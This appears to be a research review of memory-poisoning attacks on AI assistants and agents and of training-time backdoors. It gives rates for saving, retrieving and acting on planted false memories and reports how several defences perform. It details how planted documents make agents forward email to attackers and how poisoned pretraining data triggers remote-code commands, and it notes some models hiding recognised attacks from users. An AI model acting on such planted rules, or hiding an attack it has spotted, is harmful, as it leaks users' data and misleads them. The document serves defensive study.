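Yang and colleagues tested this by loading about 48 harmless conversations into memory before the attack. The planted text then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks with any memory system. It still affected at least one later task in 45% of runs with Memora, the most vulnerable system. It affected no later tasks with Letta, which had the highest rate when memory started empty.

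## False memories measured in three steps: written, retrieved, used

A false memory does harm only if an assistant saves it, finds it again in a later session and relies on it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measures these steps separately on six models. The attacker in the study controls only a document, such as a web page or an email, that the user asks the assistant about. The attacker can't see the assistant's system prompt or memory and takes no part in later conversations.

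The attacker wants the assistant to save something false about its user. It could be a favourite brand, a political opinion, a debt, or a standing preference about how an agent should work, such as where to send backups. A false preference is saved as a fact but works as a delayed instruction, because an agent that believes it will carry it out.

### Three rates

The researchers paired 700 documents with false memories. The memory was meant to change what an assistant says in 500 pairs and what an agent does in the other 200. The documents came from 15 sources, including court rulings, patents, code and tweets. The researchers also imitated how commercial assistants present uploaded files and memories, relying partly on leaked system prompts.

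They define three rates:

writing rate = false memories saved / documents tested

retrieval rate = saved memories that reach the model in a later session / saved memories

use rate = later sessions in which the assistant's behaviour reflects the memory / later sessions with the memory in context

A save counts only if it keeps the attacker's meaning, which another language model judges.

Measuring the steps separately shows where an attack fails and avoids small samples in the later steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 13 of the 200 memories (6.5%) meant to change an agent's actions, too few to study retrieval and use. The researchers therefore put 400 of the false memories in the store themselves for the later sessions.

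To get realistic wording, the researchers asked each model directly to save each memory. When a model refused, they used another model's version. Sonnet 4.6 saved only 56.5% of the action memories even when the user asked it to, so its use rate is based partly on memories it would not have written.

### What the assistants saved

The table shows how often false memories are written when the model saves memories itself with a tool, and when a separate language model, the manager, decides what to keep.

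| Model | Speech, model saves | Action, model saves | Speech, manager saves | Action, manager saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |

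The manager saw the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so the false claim had to appear in the reply first. This is safer than the Bedrock set-up that Unit 42 attacked, where the summarising model also read the web page. In a smaller test of five managers, the average writing rate ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the manager used for the figures in the table.

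The rates depend on the product as well as the model. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a system prompt and memory tool like Claude's or Gemini's. The rates also depend heavily on the attack. With text from an earlier study, GPT-5.4 saved only 3.0% of the memories meant to change its speech, while Gemini-3.1-Pro saved 62.4%. Testing with only that text would have made GPT-5.4 look much safer than Gemini-3.1-Pro.

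When Sonnet 4.6 saved nothing, it openly refused 42% of the time for speech and 61% for actions, often telling the user that the document contained a suspicious request. The other models mostly answered the question and ignored the request. In some examples, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 recognised the attack in their internal reasoning but didn't tell the user. A user who isn't warned has no reason to distrust the document and may give it to another assistant.

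### Relevance works as the trigger

Half of the later sessions were about a subject related to the false memory, and half were not. The table shows the use rates, each measured over 100 sessions.

| Model | Conversation, related | Conversation, unrelated | Agent task, related | Agent task, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 0% | 79% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 0% | 83% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85% | 6% | 80% | 11% |
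| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 5% | 82% | 12% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 83% | 5% | 89% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 2% | 60% | 6% |

As with other planted facts, the trigger is a later request on the same subject. The request leads the system to retrieve the false memory and makes that memory look useful to the model. When a memory manager chose which memories to retrieve, it retrieved the false one for 90% to 98% of related requests and 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. The assistant can then follow the false memory while seeming to do what the user asked.

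In some systems, relevance matters less at the retrieval step. Many products put every memory in the context, so the false one is always there. Others always return a fixed number of stored notes, choosing those closest in meaning to the request. With that method, the system retrieved the false action memories for at least 98% of unrelated agent tasks, even when it returned only five notes from a store of 40 to 60. The researchers think this is because requests to an agent resemble the work preferences they had planted. The other notes may also have been even less relevant.

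The paper's abstract gives a use rate of 60% to 89%, but only for agent tasks related to the false memory. The agents acted on the false memory in 45.5% of all 1,200 agent tasks. The rate per request would probably be even lower for a real user, since most of their requests would be unrelated to any one memory, but the attacker may need only one related request.

The rates for conversations are less reliable than those for agents. A judging model scored each conversation from 1 to 4, and any score above 1 counted as use, so even a slight influence qualified. The rate also doesn't exclude answers the assistant would have given anyway, such as recommending a popular brand. For agents, the judging model looked for an action the agent took or attempted, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers 97.5% of the time.

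Measuring each step separately also shows where models are cautious. False memories designed to leak private data were among the hardest to get saved, but once saved, every model acted on them more often than on any other kind. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 44% of these tasks and Gemini-3.1-Pro in 67%. The models seem to be more cautious about such a request when it appears in a document than when it is in their own memory.

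### From start to finish

The chance that an attack works from start to finish is the product of the three rates. For Sonnet 4.6 on related agent tasks, with a manager that both writes and retrieves memories, it is

0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.031

or about 3%. Pulipaka and colleagues report end-to-end rates of 3.0% to 66.0% for related agent tasks, and the 3.0% is also for Sonnet 4.6.

The agreement is partly a coincidence. In the appendix that gives the 3.0%, the manager only retrieves memories, and the researchers followed each one through all three steps. Sonnet 4.6 saved three false memories in 100 attempts, the manager retrieved all three, and the agent acted on all three, which gives 0.03 × 1 × 1. Three cases are far too few to show that Sonnet 4.6 always uses what it saves, but the total is small in both calculations because the writing rate is low.

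The other four models in the appendix, which leaves out DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had rates of 60% to 66% on related agent tasks. In related conversations, all five had rates between 41% and 74%, with Sonnet 4.6 at 52%. Sonnet 4.6 therefore mainly resists memories that would change what an agent does.

A tester who multiplies the average rates for the three steps could also easily underestimate the risk. For Gemini-3.1-Pro on unrelated agent tasks, the product is 0.67 × 0.13 × 0.17, or about 1.5%, but the appendix reports 5.0%. The model saved 66 memories in 100 attempts, the manager retrieved 12, and the agent acted on five. These numbers are small, but the manager picks memories that fit the request, and the agent is more likely to use those than an average memory.

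### Tests on live products

The researchers also tried the attack by hand on three companies' websites. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and Claude, running Sonnet 4.6, each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. Kimi saved it in 22.

These tests show that the problem exists outside the simulation. They don't show how common it is, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded. That selection explains how Sonnet 4.6 could fail in 96% of cases in these tests after saving so few of the action memories in the main experiment. The counts also cover only the writing step.

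### Defences, and an attack adapted to them

In the set-up where the model saves its own memories, four defences added text to the prompt. The first was a short warning not to save anything based only on outside content. The second was a longer instruction, refined by software over many trials, to save something only when the user's own typed message asked for this. The third put markers around the document to label it as untrusted, and the fourth combined these markers with the short warning.

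The researchers tested each defence against the original attack and then against one adapted to the defences. These are the writing rates for memories meant to change speech, with the original attack first in each cell:

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short warning | 94.6% / 90.4% | 96.8% / 93.2% | 89.4% / 96.6% | 86.6% / 98.8% |
| Longer warning | 1.2% / 15.2% | 0.0% / 2.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 6.2% / 64.6% |
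| Markers | 4.6% / 4.8% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 4.8% / 3.2% |
| Short warning and markers | 1.8% / 2.6% | 16.0% / 26.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% | 3.4% / 3.0% |

Gemini-3.1-Pro and Sonnet 4.6 were easier to protect than GPT-5.4. The short warning alone cut Gemini-3.1-Pro's rate from 88.6% to zero but hardly affected GPT-5.4. On Sonnet 4.6, 21.0% of the original attacks still worked with the warning, while every other defence stopped them all.

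No defence worked well on all six models. The longer warning looked best until the attack changed and Kimi-K2.6's rate rose tenfold. Choosing the best defence for each model would have kept every model except DeepSeek-V4-Pro below 4% against both attacks. That is encouraging, but a third attack might change the ranking again.

The longer warning is close to the rule Rehberger proposed after attacking Copilot, so "Summarize with AI" links could bypass it too. Neither warning seems to interfere with ordinary use. When users directly asked a model to remember something, every model saved it at least 98% of the time. Those requests didn't include a document, though, so the test doesn't show whether an assistant would still save useful details from a file when asked.

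All four defences act before a memory is saved and do nothing about a false memory already in the store. The researchers did not systematically test deleting or correcting memories, having the user review them, or tracking where they came from.

### Signs inside the model

Another approach is to look for the attack in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. Pulipaka and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of six open models. The probes had to tell clean documents from documents with a planted request to save something. The researchers used 125 clean documents and planted a request in each at two different positions.

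A probe's AUROC is the chance that it gives a hostile document a higher score than a clean one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1. The best kind of single-layer probe had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the model, and probes that combined several layers often exceeded 0.95. The signal was usually strongest in the middle and later layers, and it hardly depended on where the request was in the document.

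A probe might work on a model it was not trained on. When the researchers used a simple method to match the two models' activations, the probes scored close to chance. When they instead rotated one model's activations to line up with the other's, most scores were between 0.74 and 0.85, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for similar probes trained on the target model itself.

These probes detect planted text, not whether an attack will succeed. They worked very well on GPT-OSS-20B, even though it never saved a false memory in these tests. The researchers believe the probes detect how the model processes the request and not just its wording. The experiment can't fully separate the two, because the clean documents had nothing planted in them. Harmless text addressed to an assistant might also trigger the probes.

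A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose one document in 10,000 is hostile, and the probe catches it but also flags 1% of the clean ones. About 100 of every 101 alarms would be false. Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a developer who rents a model through an API would depend on the provider to run the probe. The paper reports no test against attackers who know about the probes.

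Scanning the document with a second language model needs no such access. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of hostile documents and no clean ones. It also located the planted passage more than 95% of the time, so software could remove it and keep the rest of the document. The smaller scanners did much worse.

### Office agents that save whatever arrives

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, studied an office assistant that processes incoming email and calendar invitations automatically. In one example, an email announces a colleague's new address, and the agent later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. They wrote 16 such scenarios and ran them on five memory designs and four models, mostly small or older. Each agent started with memories of a simulated working week.

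The agents stored the hostile text about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour in about 60% of tests. It is unclear from the paper whether the 60% covers all tests or only those in which the agent retrieved the text. Either way, the result broadly matches Pulipaka and colleagues' finding that a false memory often changes an agent's behaviour once a related request comes. Every scenario included a request that matched the planted text, so the study did not test unrelated tasks.

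The 98% means something different from the writing rates above because these agents save almost everything that arrives, so an attacker has no decision to influence. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite what they save, sometimes failed to store the text. ExpeL was also the least likely to act on it, probably because it treats memories as examples of past work rather than facts.

The two studies' detection results differ more. Torres and colleagues ran their emails through two existing detectors of prompt injection. A model trained for the purpose caught none. A prompted GPT model caught 85% of the emails that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or asked politely. Gemma's near-perfect result came from a test on overt instructions, many of them to update a memory. An email to an agent that saves everything needs no such instruction, so Gemma would probably do worse on it.

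Torres and colleagues also built a defence that scores each memory before the agent saves it and screens memories again on retrieval. Its strictest form cut the attacks' average success rate to below 12% on three models and to 20% on the fourth, with little loss of usefulness. They did not test it against an attacker who knew about it. Given what happened to the longer warning on Kimi-K2.6, the 12% figure is probably optimistic.

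Yang and colleagues, whose MemoryDojo benchmark also tracks the three steps, found much lower use rates. Four of their five memory systems stored the planted text at least 97% of the time, even though it was not adapted to the system. When the text was retrieved in a later task, the agent pursued the attacker's goal only about a quarter of the time, or 14% with Mem0. Relevance may explain much of the gap, because the later tasks were in the same broad area as the attack, such as banking, but the researchers did not write each one to match the planted text. On tasks from other areas, agents retrieved the text less often and were less likely to act on it.

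The same breakdown helps explain why planted text had less effect in a full memory. With two of the systems, A-MEM and Memora, the retrieval rate fell by more than 30 percentage points, while the use rate stayed just above 10%. The other notes made the planted one less likely to be retrieved, but the agent was about as likely to use it once it was.

An agent that acts on a false memory may also record what it did, which creates a second note with the same content. In 18% to 40% of the later tasks where the planted text reappeared, depending on the system, at least part of it came from a note written or altered after the original attack. A user who deletes the first false memory may therefore leave copies behind.

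## Twenty-nine model endpoints: storing an instruction and acting on it

In *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers*, Leong (2026) also gave separate scores for saving a planted instruction and for acting on it, testing 29 endpoints from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. An endpoint is a model as a provider serves it under a particular name. The October 2026 version of the paper corrects an error that had made many of these models look much safer than they are.

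### Four sessions that share a memory

The agent works in a simulated office with a document store, a memory, a calendar and email. In the first session, the user asks it to look up the organisation's compliance rules and save any it finds. The attacker has planted one document that looks like an internal memo and says that copies of outgoing emails must go to an outside address. The next two sessions are a harmless calendar task and a harmless search. The trigger comes in the fourth session, when the user asks the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project status email to the team.

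The software wipes the conversation after each session, so the agent can't reread the memo there. The memo stays in the document store, where the agent could find it again, but that copy seems to matter little when the memory works. In a separate test of GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, both models leaked in all 50 runs without a defence, and neither searched the documents during the final session.

Leong recorded whether the agent called the save tool in the first session, whether the attacker's address was in memory afterwards, and whether the agent tried to send an email to that address in any session. Any such attempt counts as a leak. The logs include the recipients the agent chose but not what the simulated email tool returned.

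The user in this study tells the agent to save rules and later to review them, steps that an attacker would otherwise have to bring about. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would pick up such a rule unprompted. In contrast, Pulipaka and colleagues, who measured writing, retrieval and use separately, had a user who only asked about a document. Leong is the study's only author, and nobody has independently replicated it.

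### What the agents stored and what they did

Leong ran the test ten times on each endpoint and another 30 times on four of them, for 410 runs in all. Seven endpoints leaked in at least nine of ten runs, and 11 more leaked in some runs.

| Result | Endpoints |
|---|---|
| Leaked in 9 or 10 of 10 runs | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, o3, o3-mini |
| Leaked in 3 to 6 of 10 runs | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.4-pro, o4-mini |
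| Leaked less often | GPT-5.5 (8 of 40); Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1 of 10 each) |
| Never leaked, but usually stored the address | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Never leaked, and saved notes without the address | Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-5.6-luna |
| Never leaked, and stored the address only in security warnings | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 |
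| Never leaked, and saved nothing | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 5 |

Counting calls to the save tool would have overstated how often several of these models stored the attacker's instruction. Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-5.6-luna called it in 24 of their 30 runs, but the attacker's address was never in memory afterwards. Leong did not establish what they had saved instead. Checking memory for the address isn't enough either, because three Claude models saved it only to warn against it.

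Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 both saved nothing. Opus 4.5 wrote in eight of its ten runs that it would not save the rule. A content filter ended every session in which Opus 5 retrieved a document, so the absence of saved rules is not evidence that Opus 5 resisted.

Ten runs are too few to rank the endpoints. GPT-5.5 leaked in none of its first ten runs, then in eight of the 30 Leong added the next day. The difference could be chance, or the provider may have changed something overnight. Leong reached the models through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to providers, and could not confirm which build of each model ran. But some gaps are too large to be chance. GPT-5.1 leaked in all ten runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5, leaked in only one, so a newer model is not always safer.

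All 410 runs also used the same planted memo. In a separate test of the first session alone, changing the document's framing raised the share of runs in which GPT-4o saved the instruction from zero to 100%, and lowered GPT-5.1's share from 47.5% to zero. A model that doesn't save an instruction from one document may therefore save it when the document is framed differently.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also scores saving instructions and acting on them separately. Across four combinations of agent and model, instructions saved from outside content redirected 59% to 76% of later decisions.

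### Why three clean records did not show resistance

GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never leaked in 40 runs each, although the attacker's address was in memory in 40, 33 and 31 of those runs, respectively. The agents looked up the note in the final session and the memory returned the address each time, so retrieval had not failed. A plausible explanation is that these models read the planted rule and declined to follow it.

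The logs do not support that conclusion. GPT-5.4 and Haiku 4.5 sent no email in their 80 runs, and GPT-5.6-sol sent one, which went only to the team. The user had asked only for a draft and had supplied no news about the project. GPT-5.4 usually produced a template and pointed out that the week's updates were missing. In 39 of its 40 runs, its final answer also named the attacker's address as part of a rule that applied, so it had accepted the rule but had no email to apply it to.

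Leong then changed the final request so that the user supplied three project updates and asked the agent to draft the email and send it to the team. Leong ran each endpoint 20 more times, starting again from the first session, and included GPT-5.1 as a comparison because it had already leaked every time.

| Endpoint | Draft only: sent any email | Draft only: leaked | Content and send request: sent any email | Content and send request: leaked |
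|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

GPT-5.4 went from never leaking to always leaking. Every email the first three endpoints sent also went to the team, so the user's task still looked done.

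The new request both gave the models something to send and asked them to send it, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Leong also wrote the request after seeing the first results and tried only one wording. Even with these limits, the first results don't support the original reading, because a model shows resistance only when it sends the email and leaves the attacker out, and these models had almost no occasion to do that in the first test.

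The draft-only request has another problem. GPT-5.1 sent the email in all ten runs, though nobody had asked it to. The first test's ranking of the 29 endpoints therefore reflects both how readily a model sends an email without being asked and how it responds to the planted rule.

The drafting tool's output may have contributed to such sending. In an early version of the simulation, the tool returned a message that the task was complete, and some models stopped there and looked safe. Leong replaced that message with an instruction to send the draft next. The tests on the 29 endpoints used the same underlying tools, so some of the leaks after a draft-only request may be partly due to that instruction. This matters less in the follow-up, where the user did want the email sent.

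GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku 4.5 left the attacker out of many emails in the follow-up, and their stored notes help explain why. In 17 of their 40 runs, the note was a plain instruction to forward emails, and 11 of those runs leaked. In the other 23, the note was a warning, a request to verify first, or missing, and none leaked. GPT-5.6-sol leaked in all five runs where it had stored a plain instruction, so its caution seems to lie mainly in how it writes notes. Haiku 4.5 leaked in only six of 12 such runs. The samples are small, and a model that happens to be cautious in the first session of a run may also be cautious in the last for a reason unrelated to the note.

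Differences in the later request may also help explain why GPT-5.4's rates for instructions planted in memory differed so much between the Sleeper Attack benchmark and CarryoverBench.

### An empty document store and a broken memory

The study had produced another misleading zero before the draft-only result. In an initial screening, Leong tested 21 endpoints ten times each and found no leaks, which seemed to show that leading commercial models were safe from an attack that worked on many open ones.

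The document store did not contain the planted memo, so when the user asked each agent to find compliance rules and save them, there were none to find. GPT-5.1, o3-mini and o4-mini still called the save tool in every run, so Leong classed them as models that store a hostile rule without acting on it. When the memo was in place and the memory worked, GPT-5.1 and o3-mini leaked in all ten runs, and o4-mini leaked in three of ten.

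Leong drew a general rule from this, the Retrieval-Fidelity Criterion. A test is informative about this kind of attack only if the agent can retrieve the planted document by the same route it would use in a real attack. Before Leong proposed the criterion, 210 runs had failed to meet it.

A second collection of runs, from June to September 2026, did include the memo. Most OpenAI models still seemed to store the rule and rarely act on it, with leak rates between 0% and 12.5%. The cause was a programming error in the test script, which passed the memory tool an extra value and shifted the others by one place. The tool saved the note's title in place of its text, and the text was lost. When the agent later looked up its note, it got back only the title, without the rule or the address. It could leak only if it found the memo again in the document store.

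To confirm this, Leong ran GPT-5.1 with and without the error on the same day. It leaked in all ten runs with the corrected script and in none of the ten with the error put back. In the old data, GPT-5.1 had leaked in 12.2% of 172 runs and o3 in none of 40. After the correction, o3 leaked in nine of ten.

The error was hard to spot because the old scoring counted a call to the save tool as proof of storage, and the agents were making those calls. The new version reads the note back after the first session. This check would have exposed both the empty document store and the broken memory at once.

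The October version withdraws several other claims that rested on the faulty data, including that removing an agent's ability to look up notes makes attacks more successful and that a stricter system prompt stops leaks on GPT-5 and GPT-4.1. It also withdraws a statement that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had received the findings before publication, because nobody had notified them. Leong found the memory error by auditing the scripts and has described the corrections in detail. This makes the current figures more credible than the old ones, though an outside replication would help more than further self-correction.

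### Six defences and where they sit

An older part of the study compares six defences, using a separate test program that didn't have the memory error. Leong ran each of nine open models through the same four sessions 40 times without a defence and 40 times with each defence. An equal number of control runs, which had no planted document, produced no leaks. There were 5,040 runs in total.

| What the defence acts on | What it does | Attack success rate |
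|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no defence) | | 88.6% |
| The user's message | Keeps only the parts that seem relevant | 88.9% |
| The user's message | Looks for known injection patterns | 88.9% |
| Retrieved documents | Scores each one with a small trained classifier | 88.9% |
| Retrieved documents | Asks a small language model whether each one is malicious | 88.9% |
| The system prompt | Adds four security rules | 77.8% |
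| The agent's tools | Removes the tool that reads stored notes | 11.1% |

The two defences that check the user's message could not have worked, because the message was harmless and the hostile text was in a document. This was predictable without an experiment, but the result is a useful warning to anyone who relies on such a filter.

The two filters on retrieved documents did receive the memo but never flagged it. One was a classifier built from only 60 examples. The other was a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a version with 7 billion did no better. Leong then showed the memo to three much stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each flagged it in all 50 trials and raised no false alarms in 50 trials with harmless compliance documents. A filter in this position can therefore catch this memo if its model is strong enough. Leong did not test the stronger models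 as part of a working agent, and all 50 trials with the memo repeated the same attack.

GPT-5.1 succeeded as a judge, although as an agent it saved the memo's rule and acted on it in every run. This is probably because the judge was asked whether a document was malicious, while the agent was asked to collect the organisation's rules. A separate check might therefore help even if it uses the same model as the agent.

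Adding security rules to the system prompt seems to have helped a little, but only because one model, Qwen-3.5-122B, improved. Of the other eight, seven leaked as before and one had not leaked even without the rules. In a later test with commercial models, Leong tried a more specific prohibition on following email rules found in memory. GPT-5.1 followed the prohibition in all 50 runs, and GPT-4.1-mini in none of its 50. Marking the recalled note as unvalidated, without the prohibition, had no effect on either model.

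Taking away the tool that reads stored notes stopped the leaks on eight of the nine models, but some models could still reach the planted rule in other ways. Removing the tool also defeats much of the purpose of having a memory. Leong found no loss of usefulness, but only on a task that didn't require the agent to remember anything.

A monitor can also watch for a suspicious sequence of actions, such as reading a note and then sending an email, but an agent with a memory routinely does this for good reasons. A companion paper, *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026), reports that such a monitor wrongly flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless runs in tests on 13 models. The paper withdraws an earlier recommendation to use the sequence as a first filter.

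In the main comparison, almost every combination of model and defence gave the same result in all 40 runs, so the 360 runs for each defence are closer to nine independent trials. Leong also chose models that had already leaked in a screening test, and all nine saved something in every attack run. The comparison therefore tests only whether a defence stops an agent from acting on a rule it has already stored.

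### When a defence deserves the credit

Leong also built a seventh defence that leaves the memory in place but removes forwarding instructions, and any email address that is not in the user's current message, from recalled notes before the model sees them. On three models, this cut the leak rate from 100% to zero in 40 runs each. It is a prototype, and an attacker who knew how it worked could probably write notes that it would miss.

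Leong reports no result for the reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they act, even where their figures looked just as good. This is because the study's second rule, the Defence Attribution Validity Criterion, credits a defence only if the undefended model still leaks when the experiment is repeated after a restart. The runs with and without the defence must also match until the defence first acts.

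Qwen-3.5-122B failed the first condition. Without a defence, it leaked in 60 of 60 runs after one start of the software that runs the model and in none of five after another, with the same weights and prompts. A useless defence tested after the second start would have appeared to stop every leak. The apparent benefit of the security rules in the system prompt came from this model's results, so that benefit is doubtful too.

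One version of GLM-4.7-Flash failed the second. It leaked every time without the defence and never with it. But in the first session, before the defence had anything to edit, the undefended agent saved four notes and the defended agent saved only one, so something other than the defence's edits had already made the runs different. Turning on the defence also added an unused tool to the agent's list. This may explain the difference, but Leong has not tested it.

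The presence or absence of an unused tool can coincide with large changes in behaviour. In another test, removing the tool that reads notes made five of six models much less likely to save the planted rule, although they had no need to read notes at that stage. None of the five then leaked. Someone who saw only the leak rates would have concluded that the defence blocked recall, but in most runs there was nothing in memory to recall.

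### A test of whether the date matters

Another result that did not replicate led to the date test. In April 2026, the open model QwQ-32B put the attacker's address in a draft email but never sent it. In June, on the same computer with the same weights and settings, it sent the email in all ten runs.

Leong compared the April and June logs step by step. The first session was identical in both. The second differed only in the calendar date that the simulation supplied, which the agent did not save. In the third, one token in the model's reasoning differed, and so did the name the agent gave to a stored note. In the fourth, the April agent stopped after drafting, while the June agent went on to send the draft. The date is one possible cause, but the April records left out details such as the operating system and graphics driver, so the cause is unknown.

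To see whether other models were sensitive to the date, Leong ran the attack on five of them with the simulated date set to 15 March, 17 April or 25 June 2026. Each combination of model and date had between 25 and 59 runs. No model's results differed significantly between dates. The lowest p-value was 0.49, and significance required 0.017 or less.

This finding is less conclusive than it sounds, because three of the five models never saved the rule and never leaked on any date, so they could not have shown an effect. The finding rests on the other two, from the MiniMax and Nemotron families. A further test on local computers, with seven models, two dates and five runs each, produced usable data for only two Qwen models, whose results were the same on both dates.

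The planted rule applied to every outgoing email and did not mention a date. The experiment could therefore detect only whether a different calendar date changes how a model behaves in general. Nobody tested whether these models would act on an instruction that waits for a particular day.

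## Backdoors trained into an agent, compared with planted text

In most of the attacks described so far, the agent acted on text that anyone who looked in the right place could have read, such as a memo, a note or a tool's description. With a training-time backdoor, the model learns from its training data to take a certain action when a trigger appears. The condition becomes part of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so there is no written instruction to read.

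A February 2026 Microsoft post describes "sleeper agents" that Anthropic researchers built in 2024. These models behaved normally until a trigger appeared, and the researchers found that several kinds of later safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Li and colleagues' Sleeper Attack has a similar name but does not change the model's weights.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes both kinds of attack with one formula. An agent's next action, a, depends on the weights θ, the current input x, the environment e (such as retrieved documents), the memory m and the settings of the surrounding software, h. The function T equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is not:

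p(a | x, e, m, h) = p_malicious if T(x, e, m, h) = 1, and p_benign if T(x, e, m, h) = 0

A trained backdoor puts this rule into θ, while planted text puts it into m, e or h and leaves θ unchanged. The agent may send the same email to the same attacker in both cases, so one cannot tell from a log of its actions which kind of attack occurred.

### Poisoned documents in the first stage of training

In pretraining, a model learns from a vast collection of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, developers then use smaller datasets, which they control more closely, to teach the model to follow instructions and use tools. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a backdoor planted only in pretraining would survive post-training.

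The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. Each model then went through clean post-training, the last stage of which rewarded it for completing command-line tasks. The attacker wanted the agent to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name. An employee of that company might type such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker would not have to do anything after training.

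| Model size | Ordinary trigger, at least 1 of 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, at least 1 of 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These are averages over three training runs, using the more effective of two kinds of poisoned data. With the other kind, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 3.2% in 32 attempts with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one.

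Hu and colleagues emphasise the 32-attempt rate because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt rate is a better guide to what would happen to one user on one occasion. If every request with the rare trigger had a 1.8% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed about 44% of the time (1 − 0.982³² ≈ 0.44). The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes were concentrated in a few requests and in some of the training runs.

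The gap between the two triggers is probably due in part to the requests they appeared in. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running something is a natural step. The rare trigger appeared in unrelated tasks, such as checking log files, and the researchers had excluded requests to download or install anything. A fairer comparison would test each trigger in the same requests.

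Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the attacker's command in none of their answers on a standard set of command-line tasks and in at most 0.06% on another set. Neither set consisted of setup requests, though, so these figures don't measure how often a path with some other company's name would set off the backdoor. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on general benchmarks, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size, so a developer who checked only these scores would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

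The backdoor worked better in larger models, and Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. That is a long extrapolation from a model with 4 billion parameters. Results also varied widely between training runs. At 1.7 billion parameters, the final success rate with the ordinary trigger ranged from 24% to 84%.

A share of 0.1% came to about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, a single run of the 4-billion-parameter model still issued the command for 1.4% of requests in 32 attempts. With 250 documents, the backdoor failed in all five runs. Matsuoka cites earlier work by Souly and colleagues in which 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish in response to a trigger, so a harmful action seems harder to train into a model than gibberish. Hu and colleagues added the documents to the training data themselves, so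 their study does not show whether an outsider could get that many past a company's filters.

### Three ways into an agent's training

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied a later stage, in which developers train an existing model on transcripts of agents at work. The attacker wanted the finished agent to send the user's data to an outside server when a trigger appeared. The researchers tested three points where an attacker could introduce the backdoor, using one benchmark of customer-service tasks and one of website tasks.

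| Entry point | What the attacker controls | Leak rate, customer service | Leak rate, websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Some of the transcripts | 97.1% (2.5% of examples poisoned) | 99.1% (1% poisoned) |
| Base model | The model the developer starts from | Above 90% after clean training | 100% after clean training |
| Environment | A page or tool that an agent uses while producing transcripts | 100% (5% poisoned) | 91.7% (2.3% poisoned) |

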